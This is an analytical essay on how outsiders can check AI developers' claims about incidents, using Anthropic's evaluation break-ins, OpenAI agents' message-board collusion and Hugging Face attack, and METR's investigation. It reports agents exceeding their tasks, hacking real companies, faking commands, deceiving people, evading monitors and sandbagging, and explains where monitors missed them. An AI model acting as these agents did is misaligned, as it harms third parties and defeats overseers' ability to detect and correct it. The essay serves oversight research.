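The main objection to this view is privacy, and removing users' names may not be enough to meet it. OpenAI gave the court a well-known example. In August 2006 AOL, an American internet company, published the searches of 650,000 users, with each user's name replaced by a number. Because each user's number stayed the same, anyone could read all of one person's published searches together. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Two *Times* reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. This is called re-identification. The reporters didn't need her full name to appear in the searches, because few people fitted all of the clues.

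The *Times* sample is safer than AOL's data in one respect, because a reader could seldom combine clues from many conversations by the same person. It contains 20 million conversations out of tens of billions, so someone with 1,000 conversations would have only one or two in it on average. But one long conversation can be enough to identify someone, for example if the user pasted in a CV. OpenAI also pointed out that its software was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details or a company's source code.

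On the other hand, these conversations are less private than many users probably assume. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people already read some ChatGPT prompts, including ones with sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. That doesn't mean users agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read them too, but it weakens the argument that no outsider could read a sample under strict rules.

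Each way of protecting users also takes something away from the person checking the claim:

| Protection | What an outsider sees | What they can contest | What they cannot contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified logs | Whole conversations with identifying details masked | The number of incidents, the definition used, and how many the developer's search missed | Anything that depends on a masked detail, such as whether two conversations came from the same user |
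| Secure room | Original or lightly masked logs on machines that the developer controls | All of the above, and possibly links between conversations | Whether the developer loaded every log, unless they have an independent list |
| Aggregate summary | Totals and percentages | Whether the figures fit the developer's other statements | Whether the developer classified any particular conversation correctly |

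De-identification works well unless it masks the evidence. News Plaintiffs complain that the second version of the sample still masked many of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

Aggregate summaries have some use. OpenAI once published a study of a million ChatGPT messages that no member of the research team was allowed to read. News Plaintiffs (2025) cited the study in court to dispute that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the publishers, because it suggested that 14% to 24% of users looked for information about things such as people, current events and recipes. But the publishers could not have used the study to count copied articles.

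Some privacy techniques make summaries almost useless for detecting a single incident. Nicholas mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that one person's data has little effect on them. In its standard form, any given result is at most *e*^ε times as likely with that person's data as without it, where the publisher chooses ε. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7. So if a single user's conversation makes a claim of "no incidents" false, the published figure is at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be if the claim were true, which is weak evidence. The technique works well for a harm that affects thousands of people, because noise of a few cases hardly changes the total.

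A secure room avoids most of these losses, but visitors depend on the developer that runs it. In 2024 OpenAI gave the publishers machines on which to search its training data. The publishers told the court that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software, interrupted their searches, and erased their programs and results from one machine. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had asked for the change that caused the loss, that it affected only a temporary drive, and that the publishers only had to run their searches again. The publishers could take the dispute to a judge, but researchers in a voluntary programme would need an equivalent, such as a regulator who can order the developer to restore their access. They would also need a copy of their work stored somewhere the developer cannot delete it.

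## When a developer says there were no other incidents

Each way of letting outsiders read the logs sacrifices some privacy or secrecy, or takes staff time. That is hard to justify if developers' own searches already find nearly every incident. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which searched its transcripts twice in 2026, published the numbers and admitted what the first search had missed. "We found no others" can be strong evidence or almost none, so interpreting those numbers takes a little statistics.

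### What an empty search shows

Suppose that a share *p* of a developer's transcripts contain an incident, and that someone reads *n* of them, chosen at random. Each transcript has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after an empty search, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *n* random records contain no incidents, the rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983), an article for doctors, popularised this "rule of three".

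The rule assumes the search detects every incident in the transcripts it covers. If the search has recall *r*, a random transcript produces a hit with probability *p* × *r*, and the limit rises to 3/(*rn*). Suppose a developer has 100 million transcripts, searches 100,000 of them at random with 80% recall, and finds nothing. The limit is then 3/80,000, so the full 100 million could still contain up to about 3,750 incidents.

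A developer that searches all of its logs can make a much stronger claim, because it misses an incident only when the search fails to detect it. With 80% recall, the search would miss both of two incidents only 4% of the time, so finding nothing is strong evidence that there was at most one.

| Transcripts searched, out of 100 million | Recall | Incidents that could remain after finding none (95% confidence) |
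|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at random | 100% | About 3,000 |
| 100,000 at random | 80% | About 3,750 |
| 1 million at random | 80% | About 375 |
| All | 80% | 1 |
| All | 50% | 4 |
| All | 20% | 13 |

Searching all the logs instead of a sample matters far more here than improving recall. But the last three rows hold only if the search misses incidents independently of one another and covers every log.

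Until July 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, as it wrote at the end of August. It also watched some high-risk evaluations in real time. Its July search found six runs in which Claude had broken into somebody's systems. If Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of the transcripts, it would have had a 53% chance of missing all six, even if the review caught every break-in in the transcripts it covered.

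### The set that the first search missed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search, and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 30 July it announced that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

All the incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The table includes the fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

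| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and extracted data; in the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious Python package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
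| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outside machine, collected more passwords and read one person's private information | The model used up its computing allowance |

In the fourth incident, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so. It then looked for other ways in.

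Anthropic missed this run in July because it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, as there were many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent overlooked a whole set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. This run dated from January, but the earliest incidents Anthropic had reported in July were from April.

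So the first search failed because it left out a set of runs, and reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped. Staff might have found the missing set eventually, but they found it because an outsider was about to receive the transcripts and someone had to work out which transcripts there were. Outside access can therefore help even before the outsider has read anything.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

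Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training runs, logs of agents working for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 52, for Claude to review. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Anthropic announced this a week after Casar asked whether the original three incidents were the only ones.

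This is much better evidence than the July search. Anthropic didn't sample, so the last three rows of the first table apply, and the result depends mainly on recall. Anthropic does not appear to have published a recall measurement. The only available clue is that the search found all four of the cases it should have found.

If the recall is *r*, the chance of finding four out of four is *r*⁴. Setting this to 5% gives *r* = 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that recall exceeds 47%. It would not be surprising if a search with recall that low had missed up to four further incidents. Someone who began by treating every possible recall as equally likely would now expect a recall of about 83%. It would be wrong to count the seven runs as seven separate tests instead of four, because the four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company in largely the same way.

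Even 47% may be too high. Anthropic designed the larger search after studying the four incidents, and its first stage looked for what they had in common. If staff adjusted the search until it caught all four, finding them again is almost no evidence that it would catch others. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since earlier searches had already found them.

Each stage can miss incidents. If the first passes 90% of incidents to Claude and Claude recognises 90% of those, overall recall is 81%. An incident that left no web address or public network address in the transcript might never have reached Claude. For example, OpenAI's agents at first communicated through a package server inside the company, which a scan for internet access could easily miss.

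Having Claude review Claude is also risky. The Claude-based monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% once Anthropic removed the chain of thought. In the incident involving the internal research model, however, the monitor needed the chain of thought. It caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and it did not flag the actions alone. A search that read each transcript both with and without the chain of thought would probably have caught both incidents. The second stage of the September search may not have used this monitor, but it could have similar weaknesses.

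Finally, the claim covers only cases of "similar or worse severity". The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October might well fall below that threshold. Anthropic's count of four also doesn't include the incident that UK AISI found in its own tests of Mythos 5.

### How to measure what a search misses

Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside works badly as a check for rare incidents. Even a reader who made no mistakes would have to read about 120 million of those transcripts to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the first stage missed ten or more incidents.

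Planting test cases takes much less work. Someone outside the search team writes or adapts, say, 50 transcripts that contain an incident and mixes them into the real logs without telling the team which they are. If the search finds 40, its recall is about 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 66% to 90%. If the search finds every planted case, 14 cases are enough to show that recall is above 80%, and 59 are enough to show that it is above 95%. The developer then removes the test cases using a list kept by the person who planted them.

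Anthropic already has suitable material. To study the incidents, it simulated parts of them and ran several models through the simulations. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs of one scenario, which would supply about 120 test cases. The transcripts would need some editing, because a reviewer might more easily spot or excuse one that looks artificial.

The placement of test cases matters as much as their number. If Anthropic had planted 59 among its 141,006 runs in July and found them all, it would have measured excellent recall and still missed the January break-in, which was in a different set of transcripts. To test coverage, someone has to plant cases where the logs are first created, including in environments run by outside partners, and check whether they reach the search. OpenAI plans something similar for its live alarms. Its technical report on the Hugging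 Face breach lists "automated probers" that will regularly test whether its controls work.

Test cases can only resemble incidents that somebody has thought of. A search that catches every planted break-in could still miss agents exchanging notes in folder names, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A second search by outsiders could help find such incidents, and it would also give another estimate of recall. If METR found five incidents in Anthropic's logs and Anthropic had found only three of them, Anthropic's estimated recall would be around 60%. METR's agreement with Anthropic would allow such a search, since it covers transcripts from outside the incident period and initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not seem to have published any findings from it yet.

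### Finding the transcript and misreading it

A developer can find an incident and still misjudge it, as Anthropic did in July when it took the models' talk of a simulation at face value. It also gave as a reason for "cautious optimism" that its most recent model had stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic's later experiments on the same transcripts undermined both judgements.

The copies of Mythos 5 that saw other machines' replies one at a time judged 79% of the replies to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to uploading the malicious package, making it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went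 outside its sandbox about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that a machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

When Anthropic interrupted the replayed attack to question Opus 4.7, the model said the company was real 89% of the time and said it had permission to attack 75% of the time. It interacted with the site about 69% of the time, but only 23% of the time when a notice on the company's system said that access was forbidden. The optimism about the research model also proved unwarranted. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time.

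Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, but still says that none of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. Anthropic acknowledges that the new account also has weaknesses. It relied heavily on AI models to grade the results, and the models' answers changed with the wording of the questions. But a reviewer who accepts a model's explanation of its own conduct will tend to classify serious incidents as harmless mistakes, which may then be left out of the count.

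### What can be said for Anthropic

Anthropic deserves more credit than a list of its errors suggests, because a company that had searched less thoroughly would have a cleaner record. Anthropic had no evident legal duty to search. When it found that its first search had missed something, it searched far more widely and disclosed the miss. It also replaced a lenient account of its models with a harsher one and urged other developers to run similar reviews.

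The September result also deserves some weight, because even if recall was only 47%, a search of that size would almost certainly have found something new if the logs had contained dozens more break-ins like the first four. Supporters of self-reporting can fairly say that Anthropic corrected its mistake within six weeks, with no regulator involved.

But the first search was honest too, and it still missed an incident. The correction began with preparations for METR's visit, so it isn't a clear example of a company checking itself. This is also only one company. Other developers have published much less about how they search, and there is little reason to assume they miss fewer incidents.

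### The warnings OpenAI already had

Staff at OpenAI saw the problem before the company's leaders understood it. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the internal package server, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around then, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

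A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy use by agents brought the server down on 4 July. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

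OpenAI had the records, and people had read some of them, but the information did not reach those who needed it. Coverage and recall, as defined for a search of logs, do not measure this kind of failure. If a regulator had asked OpenAI's leaders in June whether agents had escaped onto the internet, they might have said no in good faith. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

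OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company says its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so this is the same kind of test as checking whether Anthropic could find its four known cases again. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

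OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing all this, since outsiders could hardly have discovered what an internal team saw in May. But its account was incomplete. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, reports that visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the German wiki on 21 June. The agents' posts almost stopped the next day, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. This circumstantial evidence suggests that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki two months before the company published its 26 August reports, which do not mention the wiki by name. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes that developers should not decide whether to disclose such events. A better search would not have fixed this omission, because OpenAI had apparently already found the wiki.

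### The evaluators' own logs

Outside evaluators also run powerful models, so they face the same question about their own tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular, a security company, as the partner that built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says one incident involved several of its customers, but that it has "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached". Irregular's customers include AI developers such as Anthropic, so this statement could be true even if models broke into the systems of companies that had never dealt with Irregular, as Claude did.

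METR made a similar claim about its own evaluations on 31 August, in a post about attempts to hack its systems. METR (2026) wrote that after an "initial scan" of its evaluations, it had "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties". It gave less detail than its own reviewers expect from developers. It did not say how many runs it had scanned, how many of those runs had internet access, or what it had looked for.

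According to the same post, the thieves who stole METR's key in March used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000 before METR recognised the theft. METR's staff were used to enormous volumes of activity and strange error messages, so the theft looked like ordinary testing. An agent attacking a stranger's server during a hacking test could be mistaken for ordinary testing just as easily. METR has since expanded its logging and set up alerts for unusual use.

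METR promised a more detailed update "soon", but its list of publications showed none by late November, and no follow-up seems to have appeared elsewhere. A useful follow-up would start with the figures missing from the August statement and the results of running the same scan on transcripts known to contain a break-in.

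## What outside investigators found when they read raw logs

Outsiders have rarely read a developer's raw logs after a serious incident, so there is little direct evidence on whether reading them changes conclusions. The best example is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators worked first from transcripts that OpenAI picked and later from a much fuller set, and they recorded how their understanding changed. Controlled experiments also provide some evidence on how much access an auditor needs, but none used incident logs.

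### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August 2026. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

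METR received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the agents' main message board, from which it recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But it could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

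The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Reading the agents' reasoning changed the likely explanation for the attack. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Someone with only Hugging Face's server logs would have seen agents going after private test data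 and naturally assumed that they wanted the answers. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) still described the attack that way the day after METR published. The difference matters because securing the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

### What 1,196 more transcripts changed

OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a sensible way to reconstruct a break-in, but it can easily miss agents that organised or supported the intrusion without carrying it out themselves.

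METR could estimate how much was missing because it had two separate records of the same events. On its second visit, it drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could match only three of those to a transcript. With so small a sample, this result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the first 285 or so transcripts probably held about 30% of the attack activity.

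After its first visit, METR asked for broader data but offered to proceed with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially accepted that offer because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After METR warned in its second draft that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time, OpenAI found them with a simple search for the message board's address in all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July.

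METR traced another 100 random messages. It found the exact action that had written 93 of them, and the likely author of about six more.

| | With about 285 transcripts | With about 1,300 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI chose them | By signs of the intrusion | The first set, plus every transcript matching the board's address |
| Estimated completeness | Roughly 30% of the attack activity | A little over 90% of all activity on the board |
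| "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in messages | METR took it for a phase of a project | METR learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a leading coordinator |
| How well the agents coordinated | METR was very unsure | METR could trace projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents |
| Faked commands in the agents' own transcripts | METR had not noticed them | At least 96 transcripts contained them |

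The PHASEONE mistake shows that partial logs can mislead an honest reader. The team had the messages but lacked many of the transcripts that would have explained them, so it mistook one of the main organisers for a stage in a plan. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly during our last time on premises".

METR found the faked commands both because it had more transcripts and because it wrote a new search for tampering. An earlier search for deception had missed them. But if METR had published after its second visit and reported no faked commands, it would have based that claim on less than a third of the attack activity.

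There is no sign that OpenAI chose the first set to flatter itself, and searching for signs of intrusion should, if anything, turn up the worst behaviour. The later search had the advantage that outsiders could understand it. Anyone told that OpenAI had searched for the board's address could work out that the results would leave out agents that communicated only elsewhere, as some did.

### What METR added, and what it could not test

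OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains "essentially no verbatim model reasoning". In a companion piece, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew, apart from one key new piece of information.

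METR quoted the agents at length and described how they behaved as a group. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, partly to help their peers. One coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. It often appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but help the others. These details matter for judging what similar models might do next, and a list of intrusion steps would leave them out.

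OpenAI drew partly on METR's work when writing its own account, so the two are not fully independent. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

The agreed scope excluded several questions that METR had wanted investigators to be able to ask after an incident. The team could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, or whether agents on the board had attacked targets other than Hugging Face. Because it could not run the main model, it could not measure how often the model would repeat the behaviour.

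METR's report also makes claims of absence. The team found only weak examples of agents trying to deceive humans, mostly aimed at Hugging Face, such as malicious code submitted with a harmless-sounding description. It found no agents that had tried to warn a human, though between three and six had briefly considered it. METR cautioned that its searches could have missed much stronger cases of deception, especially if there were only a few. It also did not have time to read most of the results of its last search for agents evading security checks. So even with the raw logs, METR could not prove that something had not happened. But it told readers roughly how much of the activity it had, what it had searched for and which results it had not read.

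### Too much to read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the chunks of text that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens. If that were the average length, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, AI agents could in theory read the same material in about seven minutes.

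The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and inspected selected passages itself. METR lists several mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

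A subtler problem was that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The Sol agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the first agent might have *overstated* the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

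Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident it would have caught them, and it worried that reading the transcripts might make Sol more likely to side with the agents in them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford. Another company's model might have been less likely to side with the agents, but it could still be too charitable, as Anthropic found with its own monitor.

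The AI agents' work is easier to trust where someone could check it. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the agents estimated them from clues such as a clock reading in a command's output. The team tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates matched them to within a few minutes. Nobody can run a similar test on a summary of an agent's motives, so the chronology in METR's report is more reliable than its descriptions of what the agents in the transcripts were thinking, except where it quotes them directly.

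Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits to read the logs, which OpenAI provided for free. A university group or a small company whose systems an agent had damaged could receive the same logs but be unable to afford to read them.

### Was it independent?

Critics object mainly to OpenAI's control over the process. Jackson and Ford credit the company with inviting respected researchers, but point out that, with its own interests at stake, it chose the investigators and what they saw, and it decides what to do about their findings. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote after publication that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders voluntarily.

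The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI chose the start date because, it said, a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day. The agreed scope did not include checking whether this had happened earlier. The end date is better supported, since Hugging Face had reported cutting off the agents that day and the transcripts were consistent with this. But, as Casar objected, it excluded the later, potentially embarrassing compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

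OpenAI also had some influence over the text. It could redact non-public information, and it allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, while the private version had more than a hundred. It commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

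METR, which took no fee, nevertheless thinks the investigation set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and collected more data when they found gaps.

The critics are right about the scope, but the way METR got the fuller set of transcripts counts in its favour. METR could not compel OpenAI to hand anything over, but it could measure how much was missing and say so in public. OpenAI produced the data after seeing that warning in a draft. An evaluator entirely under OpenAI's control would not have had that leverage. Public pressure might not work as well on a company under less scrutiny, and here it did not widen the dates or the list of questions. It is therefore fair to say that METR reached its conclusions independently, but not that the scope of its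 investigation was decided independently.

METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins has a wider scope, but METR does not seem to have published the results as of early December 2026. Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular, which was not a disinterested outsider because it had built the exercises in question.

### How much access an auditor needs

Only one team investigated the Hugging Face case, so it cannot show what a similar team would have found with less access. Experiments can vary access while holding everything else fixed, as Goyal and colleagues did for three audit tasks in November 2026. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of examples and access to the audited model. At the lowest level of access, auditors saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the probabilities behind the answer and then the model's hidden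 layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average | Reduces the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 | Reduces the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger auditors |
| Detect whether a developer passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one | Raises the score by about 0.19 on average, from 0.50 | No help if the auditor sees only the answer; otherwise helps up to about 100 queries per model |
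| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Seeing one hidden layer adds 0.13 on average; further layers add very little | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

The scores for the last two tasks are the chance that the auditor rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.50, and a perfect auditor scores 1. Larger auditors did noticeably better on the first task, but size made little difference on the others.

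Lie detection is the closest of the three to reading logs, because the auditor works from transcripts. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The gap between 0.90 and 0.98 matters in a search of millions of logs, where the auditor must keep false alarms rare. If the suspicion ratings of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor may wrongly flag 1% of honest replies, a score of 0.90 means catching about 30% of the lies, and 0.98 means catching about 72%.

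Logs do not normally include hidden-layer activations, but the researchers obtained them by running each saved transcript through the model again. An investigator with a log and access to the model's internals could do the same. This is another reason to let investigators run the models involved, which METR could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which on the same assumptions means catching about 4% of lies instead of 83%. Adding more transcripts of the familiar kinds usually made performance on new kinds slightly worse, probably because the auditor learned details peculiar to the familiar lies. A developer that trains its monitor on past incidents could have the same problem with new ones.

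The manipulation task is relevant to whether an outsider could tell that a developer had swapped one record for another. With the answer alone, the auditor did no better than guessing, however much data it had, because the substituted answer was as plausible as the real one. By analogy, a million tidy log entries might not reveal a substitution, but a second record of the same events might, as the message board did for METR. Goyal and colleagues did not test logs, though they suggest adding them to future experiments. They also used small artificial models for the first two tasks and trained the detectors for the third on lies produced on instruction, so the exact numbers may not apply to real incidents.

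In an earlier experiment, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during its training, and to avoid admitting it. Four teams of human auditors then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth failed because it could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would.

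This is suggestive, but only one team lacked the extra access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be that team. The teams also knew there was something to find, while someone checking a claim of "no incidents" doesn't know whether there is.

The training data included documents about the flaws the model exploited, so a team that noticed odd behaviour could search those documents for its origin. Incident logs could similarly let an investigator follow up a suspicion that began elsewhere. But because training data explains why a model has a tendency and a log records what it did on a particular day, we can't infer from the experiment how many incidents the teams would have found in logs.

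Later work suggests that seeing inside a model gives a smaller advantage. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its text. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with planted behaviours and found that it did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read its replies. Both results are mildly encouraging for outsiders who can get transcripts but not a model's internals. They are less encouraging for those who get only a developer's summary, because every auditor in these experiments could at least read the model's output.

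## When a developer says a model lacks a dangerous capability

When a developer says that a model cannot do something, such as help a beginner make a biological weapon, the main evidence is usually a set of tests that the model failed. The model may have failed because it lacks the ability, but it may also have refused to answer, had broken tools, or been tested by people who did too little to get its best work, which evaluators call elicitation. It may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

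No number of failed runs quite proves that a model lacks a dangerous capability, although one success would disprove it. If a model fails all 50 runs of a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on its success rate. At 6%, someone who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. That limit applies only under the test conditions, and a determined attacker may have better tools and more patience than the testers did.

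### What a score of 20% can hide

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks, one attempt each, and it solves 20. Under the developer's policy, a score below 40% shows that the model lacks the ability. An outsider then reads all 100 transcripts, sorts the 80 failures by cause, and asks the developer to fix the causes it can and rerun those tasks.

| Cause of failure | Runs | What the transcript shows | Passes after a rerun |
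|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 15 | The model plans the attack, then says it will not continue | 9, with a version trained not to refuse |
| Broken tools | 10 | A program is missing, or the connection to the target drops | 6, after repairs |
| Too little effort by the testers | 20 | The model is making progress when it reaches the limit on steps | 8, with five times the limit |
| Apparent sandbagging | 5 | The chain of thought contains the right answer, but the model submits a different one | No rerun; the reader counts all 5 as passes |
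| Inability | 30 | The model misunderstands the target and never gets close | No rerun |

The reader also finds that two of the 20 successes were false, because the model had copied the answers from a file the testers left on the machine. That leaves 18 real successes. Adding the 23 from the reruns and the five apparent cases of sandbagging gives 46%, which is above the developer's threshold.

Reading the transcripts without rerunning tasks would have shown only that the true figure was between 23% and 68%. The reruns also need a control, because they give the model a second chance. If each of those 45 tasks had a 20% chance of success on any new attempt, an average of nine would pass even if nothing had been fixed. A fairer method would be to repair everything and run all 100 tasks again.

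Sandbagging is the hardest cause to identify. A model that knew the right answer but never wrote it down would look like one that didn't know it, so some of the 30 runs in the last row could belong in the row above. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

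### Results that changed when someone read the runs

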